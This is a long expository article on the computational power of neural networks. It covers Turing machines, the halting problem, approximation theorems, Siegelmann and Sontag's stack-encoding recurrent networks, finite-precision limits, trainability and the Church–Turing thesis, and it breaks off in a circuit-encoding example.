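# Neural Turing Machines and whether neural networks can represent any computation

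## Turing machines, universality and what it means for a network to compute

A Turing machine is a simple formal model of a computer, which the mathematician Alan Turing set out in 1936. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that such a machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following rules. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match examples. Since the 1940s, researchers have asked which of a Turing machine's computations neural networks can also perform. In 2014, researchers at DeepMind tried to combine the two in the Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. People now ask the same question about language models, and often answer it with theorems about something weaker than computation.

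### The machine and its tape

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing started from a person doing sums on squared paper, who sees only a few squares at a glance and has only finitely many "states of mind". Turing's machine has the same two limits. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite set of states. For each pair of current state and scanned symbol, a finite rule table gives a symbol to write, a move (one cell left, one cell right, or none) and a next state.

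Here is a complete machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts in the state "carry" with its head on the last digit.

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | halt |

A Turing machine can add one to a binary number. If the tape holds 1011 (eleven), the head reads the final 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left again, leaving 1000. It then reads a 0, writes 1 and halts, leaving 1100 (twelve). If the tape holds 111, the head changes each 1 to 0, reaches the blank to the left of the number and writes 1 there, leaving 1000.

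These three rules work for a number with a million digits as well as for one with four. Longer numbers need more tape, but the table stays the same size. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer on every input.

A Turing machine that cannot write to its tape and go back to what it wrote is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no growing memory. An automaton with two states can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but no automaton can copy lists of arbitrary length. Suppose an automaton with k states reads n binary digits and must then write them out again. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so if 2ⁿ is larger than k, two different lists must leave the automaton in the same state. From there it behaves identically on both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. An automaton with 1,000 states therefore fails on some list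 of ten digits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A Turing machine can copy a list of any length with a fixed number of states by moving back and forth, carrying one symbol at a time and marking its place.

Turing also insisted on finitely many symbols and states, arguing that with infinitely many, some would lie arbitrarily close together and the person calculating would confuse them. This argument bears on neural networks, whose internal numbers vary continuously.

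### One machine that runs all the others

So far each task needs its own machine, but Turing also designed a single machine that does the work of any other, given a description of it. He wrote state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C. With the blank as symbol 0 and the digit 0 as symbol 1, the rule "in state 1, on a blank, write 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. A whole rule table can therefore be written on a tape as a line of text.

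The universal machine keeps that text at one end of its tape, followed by a running record of the simulated machine's tape contents, head position and state. To simulate each step, it finds the current state and symbol in the latest record, compares the pair with each rule in turn until one matches, and copies out a new record with that rule's change made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* breaks this construction into routines for finding, marking, comparing and copying strings of letters. Later researchers found much smaller universal machines, including one by Yurii Rogozhin with four states, six symbols and only 22 instructions.

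A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough memory and time. Simulating one universal machine is enough, and since a universal machine can be built with only 22 instructions, many systems are Turing-complete. The definition ignores efficiency, which is why *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes Turing-completeness as a weaker notion than the one it studies.

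No physical computer is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. A laptop with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible configurations, which makes it a finite automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. People still call laptops Turing-complete, meaning that the same design would keep working if someone kept adding memory.

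*Position* (2026), a paper on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, argues that a Turing-complete system must be one fixed system that handles inputs of every length. If longer inputs require a larger model, the result is a family of models, one for each length. The paper compares this with a family of circuits, none of which is universal on its own. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine settles a yes-or-no problem in T(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for each n there is a circuit with on the order of T(n)² components that settles the problem for inputs of that length.

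### The halting problem

Programs can process the text of other programs, but no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing's 1936 paper proved a closely related result about machines that go on printing digits forever. Strachey (1965) published the much shorter popular proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, explaining that Turing had once given him a proof in a railway carriage and that he had promptly forgotten the details.

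Suppose a program T takes any program R and returns "true" if R eventually stops and "false" if R runs forever. Now let P be a program that runs T on P itself, then loops forever if the result is "true" and stops if the result is "false". T is wrong about P in both cases, so no program T can be right about every program.

The name "diagonal proof" comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and again along the top as inputs, with each cell marked "stops" or "runs for ever". The diagonal cells show what each program does when it runs on its own text. If T existed, one could write a program that does the opposite of the diagonal entry for each input. Its row would differ from every row in the table, which is impossible because the table lists all programs. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer check a version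 of the proof after supplying it with definitions and intermediate steps.

The halting proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many programs or that sometimes gives up. If a program is confined to N bits of memory, a run of more than 2ᴺ steps must have repeated a configuration and will never end, so in principle a checker can decide whether the program halts by waiting that long. With 300 bits, the wait could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network running on ordinary digital hardware is a program, so the halting proof applies to it too, as does Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

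### Networks

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by numbers called weights, w, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, such as an S-shaped one that rises from 0 to 1. Its output is σ(w·x + b). Units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights determine what the network computes. Gradient descent finds them by repeatedly making small changes to each weight that reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones.

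The idea of treating such nets as logical machinery is older than the electronic computer. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) used logic to describe nets of all-or-none neurons, and found that nets containing loops needed more complicated tools. In 1948 Turing proposed largely random nets of neuron-like units and a way to train them. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, training can bring such a net to perform any task a Turing machine can, provided that it has enough units. This is the same limitation as before, because adding units makes a bigger machine, whereas a Turing machine stays as it is and uses more tape.

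A feedforward network passes its input through its layers once. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it with the same weights for every item of input: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). It can therefore take in sequences of any length, and f closely resembles a rule table. But if each number in h has a fixed precision, meaning a fixed count of binary digits, then h can take only finitely many values and the network by itself is a finite automaton. To compute more than a finite automaton can, it needs memory that grows, either as more digits inside h or as a store outside the network.

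A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a process called attention, each layer scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to each token, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one, and blends information from those tokens in these proportions. The number of layers is fixed, so the model produces each new token in a fixed number of successive operations. People run the model in a loop, adding each new token to the text and running the model again on the longer text. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, act as working memory, but only up to the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once.

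### Approximating a function and computing one

The best-known theorems about the power of networks concern feedforward ones. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, looked at networks with one hidden layer, which calculate sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of n numbers between 0 and 1, any tolerance ε above zero and any continuous S-shaped σ, some weighted sum of N terms of the form σ(w·x + b) stays within ε of f at every point. The reason is easiest to see with a single input. A steep S-curve is nearly a step, one step minus another is a rectangular bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights approximate any continuous curve. The proof is by contradiction, so it does not show how to find the weights, and it sets no limit on N or the size of the weights.

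Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached much the same result by another route. They concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. They left open how many units a given accuracy requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a modern version that allows any continuous activation function σ that is not a polynomial, and treats it as a baseline result showing that the architecture is not fundamentally incapable of representing continuous functions.

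Universal approximation is a fairly low baseline. Lookup tables are also universal approximators of functions on strings of bits, according to the 2022 paper on recurrent convolutional networks, yet a lookup table has no answer for an entry that nobody has filled in. The more relevant limit here is that the theorems cover inputs of a fixed size within a bounded region. For example, a network with ten inputs and ten outputs can copy ten numbers, but it has nowhere to put an eleventh. Copying eleven numbers takes a different network with different weights. To a programmer, copying is one procedure that reads and stores each item until it reaches the end mark, then goes back and writes everything out. That procedure needs a loop and a store of no fixed size, and the approximation theorems provide neither.

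The tolerated error can also grow when a network computes in repeated steps. An error of 0.001 is harmless in a single pass, but it matters if the network repeatedly doubles a stored number. Each later step doubles the error too, and after ten steps it is about 1. A Turing machine does not drift in this way because its symbols are discrete.

A result about Turing machines does not automatically give a result about approximation. Recurrent networks are Turing-complete under suitable assumptions, but *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) explains that the simulations used to prove this encode their input in a form that does not fit the approximation setting. The paper therefore designs a special kind of Turing machine to connect the two kinds of result.

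### Expressible, learnable, reliable

"Neural networks can compute X" may mean several things. X is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, learnable if training finds such weights, and reliable if the trained network keeps computing it over long runs. The universal approximation theorem concerns only expressibility, and only for functions of fixed-size inputs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) criticizes people who argue from the theorem to machine intelligence, because the theorem does not establish that training on finite data will ever find the weights.

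Experiments show that a network able to express a computation may not learn it in training. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) proves that a certain network, given suitable weights, can exactly carry out any program from a class of if–then rules for a limited number of steps. When the researchers trained the network on synthetic programs, gradient descent settled far from those weights, and the trained weights lined up poorly with the individual rules. The network could still be substantially accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so training had evidently found a solution that the theorem does not describe.

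Learnability also tends to be measured by how often training succeeds. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026), researchers trained networks to become small circuits that answer questions about graphs, such as whether one point can be reached from another within six links. Training produced a correct circuit in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and in 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. Ten random starts per task were enough to find a working circuit for all fourteen tasks. The researchers also proved that the six-link circuit is correct for every finite graph of the kind they considered. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test score, though the proof assumes exact arithmetic and real hardware rounds.

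Rounding is one reason to treat reliability as a separate question. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracted finite-state machines from trained networks and proved the machines correct. The proofs apply to the networks only under further assumptions, including that stray activity inside the network stays below a bound for the entire run. The measured weights were nearly deterministic, but the paper states that finite-precision measurements do not establish that the networks match the machines over runs of unlimited length.

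The shortfall is much easier to see in language models. If each step of a task goes right with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, all of a thousand steps go right only about 37% of the time. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested openly available models on long, exhaustive jobs such as sorting identifiers and transforming tables. The accuracy of the best one, a DeepSeek model, fell from 0.909 on inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 0.554 at 128,000, where it got only 41 of 240 jobs entirely right. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task, and at the longest setting the same model scored 0.961 on arithmetic and 0.262 on tables.

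## A recurrent network that simulates any Turing machine

A recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine if its units can hold fractions of unlimited length. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* by building such a network. Pollack had earlier built a universal network whose units could multiply their inputs, and conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag found that units that only add weighted inputs are enough.

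Their network has N units, which all update at the same moment:

xᵢ(t+1) = σ(aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢ_N x_N(t) + bᵢ·u(t) + cᵢ)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, and a, b and c are fixed fractions. The function σ is "saturated-linear", which means that σ(z) is 0 when z is below 0, z itself when z lies between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. Because every weight is a fraction, every x is also a fraction, and a Turing machine can simulate the network in return. (Weights that are arbitrary real numbers would break this equivalence.)

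The range where σ returns its input unchanged is essential. If σ jumped straight from 0 to 1, each unit could only hold 0 or 1, and the network would be a finite automaton. Since N never changes, the network has to store its growing memory in the numbers x.

### Two stacks in place of a tape

A stack is a pile of symbols where a machine can only look at the top symbol, remove it (pop) or put a new one on top (push). Two stacks can simulate a tape. The right stack holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right, and the left stack holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest symbol on top. To write, the machine pops the right stack and pushes the new symbol. To move right, it pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it onto the left one, and to move left it does the reverse. An empty stack counts as blank tape.

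Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack in a single number q between 0 and 1. If the symbols from the top down are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each 0 or 1, then

q = (2w₁+1)/4 + (2w₂+1)/4² + (2w₃+1)/4³ + …

In base 4, this encoding represents every stored 0 as the digit 1 and every stored 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack is the number 0, and the stack 1,0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Each stack operation can then be computed with one line of arithmetic.

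| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1,0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | σ(4q − 2) | σ(5/4) = 1 |
| Test whether anything is there | σ(4q) | σ(13/4) = 1, so yes |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 61/64 |
| Pop | 4q − (2·top + 1) | 13/4 − 3 = 1/4 |

The pop correctly gives 1/4, the code for a stack holding a single 0. Dividing by 4 moves every digit down one place, which frees the first place for a new symbol, and multiplying by 4 moves the digits back up.

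The machine that adds one to a binary number, from the previous section, shows the whole scheme at work on 1011.

| Tape | Head on | Left stack | Right stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | fourth digit | 1,0,1 = 55/64 | 1 = 3/4 |
| 1010 | third digit | 0,1 = 7/16 | 1,0 = 13/16 |
| 1000 | second digit | 1 = 3/4 | 0,0,0 = 21/64 |
| 1100 (halted) | second digit | 1 = 3/4 | 1,0,0 = 53/64 |

The base-4 code takes twice the space of ordinary binary fractions, but it lets σ read the top symbol of a stack of any depth with a weight of 4. A stack with 0 on top always lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1, so no stack falls in the gap between them. In binary, the stack holding just a 1 would be 0.5, and a 0 followed by twenty 1s would be about 0.4999995. σ would need a very large weight in front of q to tell these apart, and longer stacks would need larger weights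 still, so no fixed weight would work.

### Control, size and speed

The rest of the network chooses the right operation. It has roughly one unit per state of the Turing machine, and the unit for the current state holds 1 while the others hold 0. To check that bits l₁ to l_k are all 1, the network computes σ(l₁ + … + l_k − k + 1), which is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise.

The network must next apply an operation only if a condition c holds. It can do this without multiplying the fraction q by the bit c, because σ(q + c − 1) gives the same answer: q when c is 1, and 0 when c is 0. Pollack's conjecture seems most plausible at this step, which looks as if it needs multiplication. For each stack, the network computes all four possible results (leave it alone, push 0, push 1, pop), uses this method to set three of them to 0, and adds the four together.

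In the 1992 construction, the network simulates each step of the Turing machine in four updates, plus extra time proportional to the length of the input. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that a universal machine with two stacks needs 84 states, so their formula of 12 units per state plus 50 gives a universal network of 1,058 units. They called this estimate very conservative. The 1995 journal version reduced the network to 886 units and made it run in real time, with one update per Turing machine step. Both are large improvements on the network in Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), which needed just under 100,000 units and ran exponentially slower than the Turing machine because it stored its stacks as tallies.

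These speeds are relative to the Turing machine, which may run for any length of time on a short input. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) contrasts this with practice, where recurrent networks make one update per input symbol. For this reason, Nowak, Svete and colleagues treat the unlimited-time result as an upper bound in *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023). They extend the result to networks that assign probabilities to strings, and find that networks restricted to one update per symbol can still simulate a class of probabilistic Turing machines with the same restriction.

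Because the halting problem is undecidable and a network of this kind can run any program, no program can decide for every such network whether a given unit ever reaches the value 0, or whether the network ever settles into a fixed state. Both questions are decidable if σ is a hard threshold, because the network then has only finitely many states to check.

### Twelve bits

The construction assumes exact fractions, but computers round them. Each stored bit uses two binary digits of q. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of 12 bits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the limit at roughly 15 zeros, which is slightly too high.

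The failure is abrupt. After twelve 0s, pushing a thirteenth leaves the rounded number unchanged, so 13 zeros and 1,000 zeros are stored as the same number. Thirteen 1s are worse, because they round up to exactly 1. The top of the stack is then read as 1, and popping it gives 4 − 3 = 1 again, so the stack never empties. A 64-bit number can hold only 26 or 27 stack bits. To hold a tape of a thousand binary cells, the network needs about two thousand binary digits across its two stacks. Each update then requires arithmetic on very long numbers, which the proof counts as a single step.

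Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that a model with B bits of internal state, and so at most 2ᴮ configurations, can by itself recognize only the regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, with fixed precision, two common designs recognize exactly the regular languages. One is a one-layer network with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), and the other is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which uses learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep. With unlimited precision, the same ReLU networks are at least as powerful as an automaton with one stack.

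Some recurrent networks cannot do even that. A linear recurrent network updates its state at each symbol by a matrix multiplication. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), which summarizes results by Grazzi and colleagues, a finite-precision linear network cannot determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s if its matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Such matrices can stretch or shrink the state but never flip its sign. The two-state automaton from the previous section can determine whether the number of 1s is odd.

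### Counting

Weiss and colleagues asked what recurrent networks can do under realistic conditions, with ordinary precision and one update per symbol. They tested whether the networks could recognize strings of n a's followed by exactly n b's. No finite automaton can do this, just as none can copy lists of any length.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) can solve this with a counter. Its memory cell c follows the rule

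new c = f·(old c) + i·(proposed change)

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell can add 1 for every a and subtract 1 for every b, and the string is balanced if it ends at 0. In a GRU, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a proposed one, both between −1 and 1. An average of two such numbers cannot leave that range, so the GRU cannot keep counting upwards. ReLU networks can count, using one number for additions and another for subtractions, although they are notoriously hard to train.

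The researchers trained networks with ten hidden dimensions on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM handled strings correctly up to n = 256, and one of its memory cells visibly acted as a counter, rising and falling. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39 onwards, well within its training range. On random test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87%.

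Beyond 256, the LSTM's count drifted. Its gates were close to 1 but not exactly 1, so it might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b, and the differences eventually added up to a whole letter. The LSTM could represent a counter, and training more or less found it, but it was unreliable on long strings.

An LSTM on real hardware is still a finite automaton subject to the 2ᴮ limit, although Weiss and colleagues describe its counting as unbounded. A 32-bit floating-point number counts exactly only up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, after which adding 1 no longer changes it. Few strings have that many letters, so the number works well enough as a counter. Used as a tape, it holds only 12 bits, and almost any interesting program needs more memory than that.

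A counter is also a much weaker memory than a stack. Weiss and colleagues point out that a machine with k counters, reading one symbol at a time, cannot recognize palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. After n symbols each counter holds at most a fixed multiple of n, so for large n the counters have far fewer possible settings than the 2ⁿ strings the machine might have read.

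### Memory that grows

A neuron with fixed precision can't store an unbounded tape. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) keeps the base-4 encoding but cuts the tape into blocks of p symbols, each short enough for one neuron to store exactly. The blocks nearest the head stay inside the network. The others go into two "growing memory modules", one for each side of the head. Each module is a stack of neurons that gains a neuron when the network pushes a block and loses one when the network pops it.

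Suppose p is 3 and the tape to one side of the head has eight symbols. The nearest two form the working block, which is stored in a neuron inside the network, and the other six fill two neurons in the module. "Guard" neurons count the symbols in the working block. When the head uses up the last of them, the network pops the next block of three from the module. When the block is full and another symbol arrives, the network pushes the full block out and starts a new one. The k-th stored neuron from the top cannot change for at least k·p steps, so most stored neurons are idle for long periods and the amount of computation per step does not depend on the length of the tape.

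For a Turing machine with Q states and G symbols, the network needs 2G + ⌈log₂Q⌉ + QG + 19 neurons and takes three updates per step. Chung and Siegelmann applied this to a small universal machine with six states and four symbols and got a universal network with 54 neurons. Without the limit on precision or the modules, 40 neurons are enough. The small network can be very slow, because its universal machine may take on the order of T⁶ steps to simulate T steps of another machine, or around 10¹⁸ steps for a program of 1,000 steps. If the number of neurons may grow, a much faster universal machine reduces this to about T log T steps.

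Without either the modules or a growing number of neurons, the bounded-precision network can simulate only Turing machines whose tape has a fixed length.

*A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020) shows that seven neurons of bounded precision can simulate any Turing machine when attached to a differentiable tape. Because the tape is differentiable, gradient descent can in principle train a network through it. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and Ororbia, 2023) describes a network of 13 neurons with bounded weights that multiplies several signals together and simulates Turing machines in real time. A network with bounded weights is still subject to the 2ᴮ limit, so something other than the weights has to grow.

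Zubić and colleagues showed that giving a finite-precision recurrent model an outside tool with M possible memory states adds no more than about log₂M bits to the model's own memory, so the combination is still a finite automaton. If the tool is an unlimited tape that the model reads and writes one cell at a time, the combination can simulate any Turing machine, with a number of internal states proportional to Q times G. For example, a model without tools needs at least 2ⁿ states to check whether two n-digit strings are equal, while one small model with a tape can do it for every n.

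### Why training does not find the encoding

Chung and Siegelmann set their weights by formula instead of training them. Their modules are not differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent could not have trained them. Siegelmann and Sontag's network does not have that problem, since σ is differentiable except at its two corners, but Weiss and colleagues still thought training was unlikely to find such a carefully arranged network. They did not prove this, but the formulas above make it easy to believe.

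Gradient descent works best when a tiny change in a weight has a modest effect on the error. In this network the effect is usually either zero or enormous. The top-reading unit computes σ(4q − 2), and 4q − 2 is always either below 0 or at least 1. σ is flat in both ranges, so a tiny change in the stack normally doesn't change what the network reads from it. But each pop multiplies a change in the stack value by 4, and each push divides it by 4. Ten pops therefore make a small change about a million times larger, and ten pushes make it about a million times smaller.

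Weights that are nearly right do not help much either. If training found a multiplier of 4.04 for the pop instead of 4, popping the stack 1,0 would leave 0.2825 instead of 0.25, and a second pop would leave about 0.14 instead of 0. The emptiness test would then give 0.57, which means neither "empty" nor "not empty". A 1% error in one weight is enough to ruin a stack of two bits, because nothing in the network pulls q back towards a valid code. The LSTM's counter tolerates errors in its weights much better. Its gates are S-shaped curves that flatten out near 0 and 1, so a wide range of weights gives almost the same gate value. Flattening q in the same way would destroy the information it stores.

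The training objective may also be a problem. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM by hand that recognizes strings of n a's followed by n b's and gives the correct probability for every next letter. They tested it up to n = 1,500 and compared it with networks of the same design trained on 1,000 random strings with n up to 21. The best trained network first failed at n = 73, just past the validation strings, which went up to n = 71.

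Although the hand-built network solved the task perfectly, it was surprisingly not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with the standard penalties on large weights. Training that started from this network could therefore move away from the correct solution. This may be because a network can lower its error by fitting accidents of the training sample, such as a slight excess of short strings. Penalties on large weights do not prevent this, because a small number can hold a lot of information, as in the stack encoding.

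Lan and colleagues conclude that more data or longer training would not fix such failures. Their evidence covers one language and one small LSTM, and it concerns counters, not stacks. They also tried an objective that penalizes the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions, so 2/5 adds a small penalty and a long decimal adds a large one. The hand-built network was an optimum under this objective, but the objective is too jagged for gradient descent to optimize. In earlier work with a similar objective, Lan and colleagues used evolutionary search instead and found networks that are correct on balanced strings of any length.

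## Networks with real-number weights and the Church–Turing thesis

The network in the previous section is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine because all its weights are fractions. Two years later, Siegelmann and Sontag allowed the weights to be any real numbers and proved that such a network can answer questions that no Turing machine can, including a form of the halting problem. Siegelmann then presented these networks as a challenge to the Church–Turing thesis. Several different claims go by that name, and whether the networks challenge the thesis depends on which claim is meant.

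### What the thesis covers

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle follow with only pencil and paper. The method must give the answer after finitely many steps if the person makes no mistakes, and must never require insight or ingenuity. The person has as much time, paper and patience as needed. The converse, that a person can calculate every function a Turing machine can compute, is easy to establish because anyone can work through the machine's rule table by hand.

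The Church–Turing thesis is a thesis and not a theorem because it relates Turing machines, which have a mathematical definition, to effective methods, which do not. In 1936 Alonzo Church defined the effectively calculable functions of positive integers as the recursive functions, which are built from a few elementary functions by fixed rules. The logician Emil Post objected that this was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition hid the need to keep checking it. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition, and later described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

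The evidence is nevertheless very good. Nobody has found a counterexample, and independent attempts to define calculability have all arrived at the same functions. Church's lambda calculus, for example, repeatedly substitutes expressions into other expressions, while a Turing machine moves a head along a tape, but both compute the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that the definitions could agree and still share an error. A similar error was possible in the 1920s, when someone might reasonably have identified the calculable functions with the primitive recursive ones, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes in advance. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive, although anyone can calculate it by rote.

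Turing's own argument avoids this problem because it starts from the person doing the calculating. One can prove that if that person works under the limits described in the first section, such as having finitely many states of mind, then a Turing machine can do the same work. Nobody has proved that those limits hold for everything a person does when calculating. Kurt Gödel rejected Church's proposal and was persuaded by Turing's, but he still doubted that the number of states of mind had to be finite, because he thought a mind keeps developing.

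Some logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that the Church–Turing thesis can be proved. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, agree with Turing that it cannot, because each proposed proof rests on a premise that has only intuitive support.

### Machines, physics and speed

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by following a procedure with pencil and paper, and a machine might be able to compute more. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, separated this thesis from the claim that machines, too, can compute only what a Turing machine can. He noted that the claim about machines is false in Newtonian physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and signals of any speed. He proved that machines working in discrete steps compute only computable functions if their parts cannot be arbitrarily small, their signals cannot be arbitrarily fast,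 and some further conditions hold. His proof deliberately excluded analog machines, whose quantities vary continuously, so it does not cover networks with real-number weights.

In 1985, David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed a still broader claim that covers all physical systems, not just machines. In Copeland and Shagrir's wording, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The claim does not require perfect accuracy because, as Deutsch observed, a machine with discrete symbols cannot perfectly reproduce a continuous quantity.

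This claim depends on physics as well as logic, as some imaginary machines show. Suppose a machine takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two minutes. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes 0 on its tape, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two minutes, the answer is on the tape. István Németi and colleagues have described a more careful version, in which an observer flies toward a rotating black hole while an ordinary computer stays on Earth. The computer can run forever while only a finite time passes for the observer. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that any real physical process is impossible for Turing machines to simulate, but they consider it premature to assert that none is.

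Another version of the thesis, about efficiency, is that a Turing machine that can toss coins can simulate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown, so that t steps become at most some fixed power of t. Quantum computers cast doubt on this version because Shor's algorithm lets them factor whole numbers in polynomial time, much faster than the best known method for ordinary computers.

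Ordinary neural networks raise none of these difficulties because they run on digital computers, as programs that multiply, add and compare numbers of limited length, and a Turing machine can do all of that. They therefore compute only computable functions, whatever their size and training. This conclusion does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis, which adds that a person following rules is also limited to computable functions. Universality results concern whether networks can compute all of these functions.

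Randomness and quantum hardware also do not make it possible to compute anything a Turing machine cannot. If a program tosses fair coins, always stops, and gives the right answer more than half the time on every input, a Turing machine can find the right answer by working through every possible sequence of tosses and taking the majority answer. A coin tossed forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could print, but nobody can choose which sequence, so the tosses cannot be used to answer a particular question. A Turing machine can also simulate a quantum computer by storing one number for each possible configuration of its bits. With 50 quantum bits that means about 10¹⁵ numbers, so the simulation is extremely slow, but this matters only for the version of the Church–Turing thesis that concerns efficiency.

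### A weight that holds the answers

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag kept the update rule, fixed number of units, and binary inputs and outputs of their earlier network. They changed only the weights, which could now be any real number, including one whose digits go on forever without a pattern.

The simplest use of such a weight is to store a table of answers. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, ..., and let W be the number whose nth digit in base 4 is 3 if program n stops and 1 if it runs forever. This is the stack code from the previous section, so W is an infinitely deep stack that was full before the network started. Suppose programs 1, 2 and 4 stop and program 3 does not. The first four digits of W then contribute 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 + 3/256 = 247/256. To look up program 3 without running it, the network pops the stack twice, which leaves 7/16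 (plus a small remainder from the later digits that does not affect the result). It then reads the top symbol with σ(4 · 7/16 − 2) = σ(−1/4) = 0, which means that program 3 runs forever.

The same trick works for any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s. If all the strings are listed in order of length, the kth digit of W can record the answer for the kth string. Reaching the right digit can take a long time, because there are 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols and more than 2 × 10¹⁵ of up to fifty. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that exponential time is enough for a network to decide every set of strings, and that almost every set needs it.

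In polynomial time, meaning a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input length n, the network can read only a polynomial number of digits of its weights. That is far too few to store a separate answer for each of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, but the digits can hold information that helps with all of them. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, compares this information to advice from an all-knowing advisor who gives a Turing machine extra bits along with its input. The advice must be the same for all inputs of length n and no longer than a fixed power of n. The problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with such advice form the class P/poly, and these are exactly the problems that real-weight networks can solve in polynomial time.

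P/poly contains the halting problem if program n is written as a row of n 1s, because there is then only one input of each length and one bit of advice settles it. But it leaves out some problems that an ordinary Turing machine can solve given more than polynomial time.

In the proof, the advice takes the form of circuits, one for each input length, written one after another into the digits of W in base 9. Within a circuit's code, a 6 starts a new layer and a 0 starts a new gate. Two digits give the gate's type (42 for AND, 44 for OR, 22 for NOT). Then comes one digit for each gate or input in the layer below, 4 if there is a wire from it and 2 if there is not. One of Siegelmann and Sontag's examples has three inputs and the code

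6 042444 044424 022242 6 044444.

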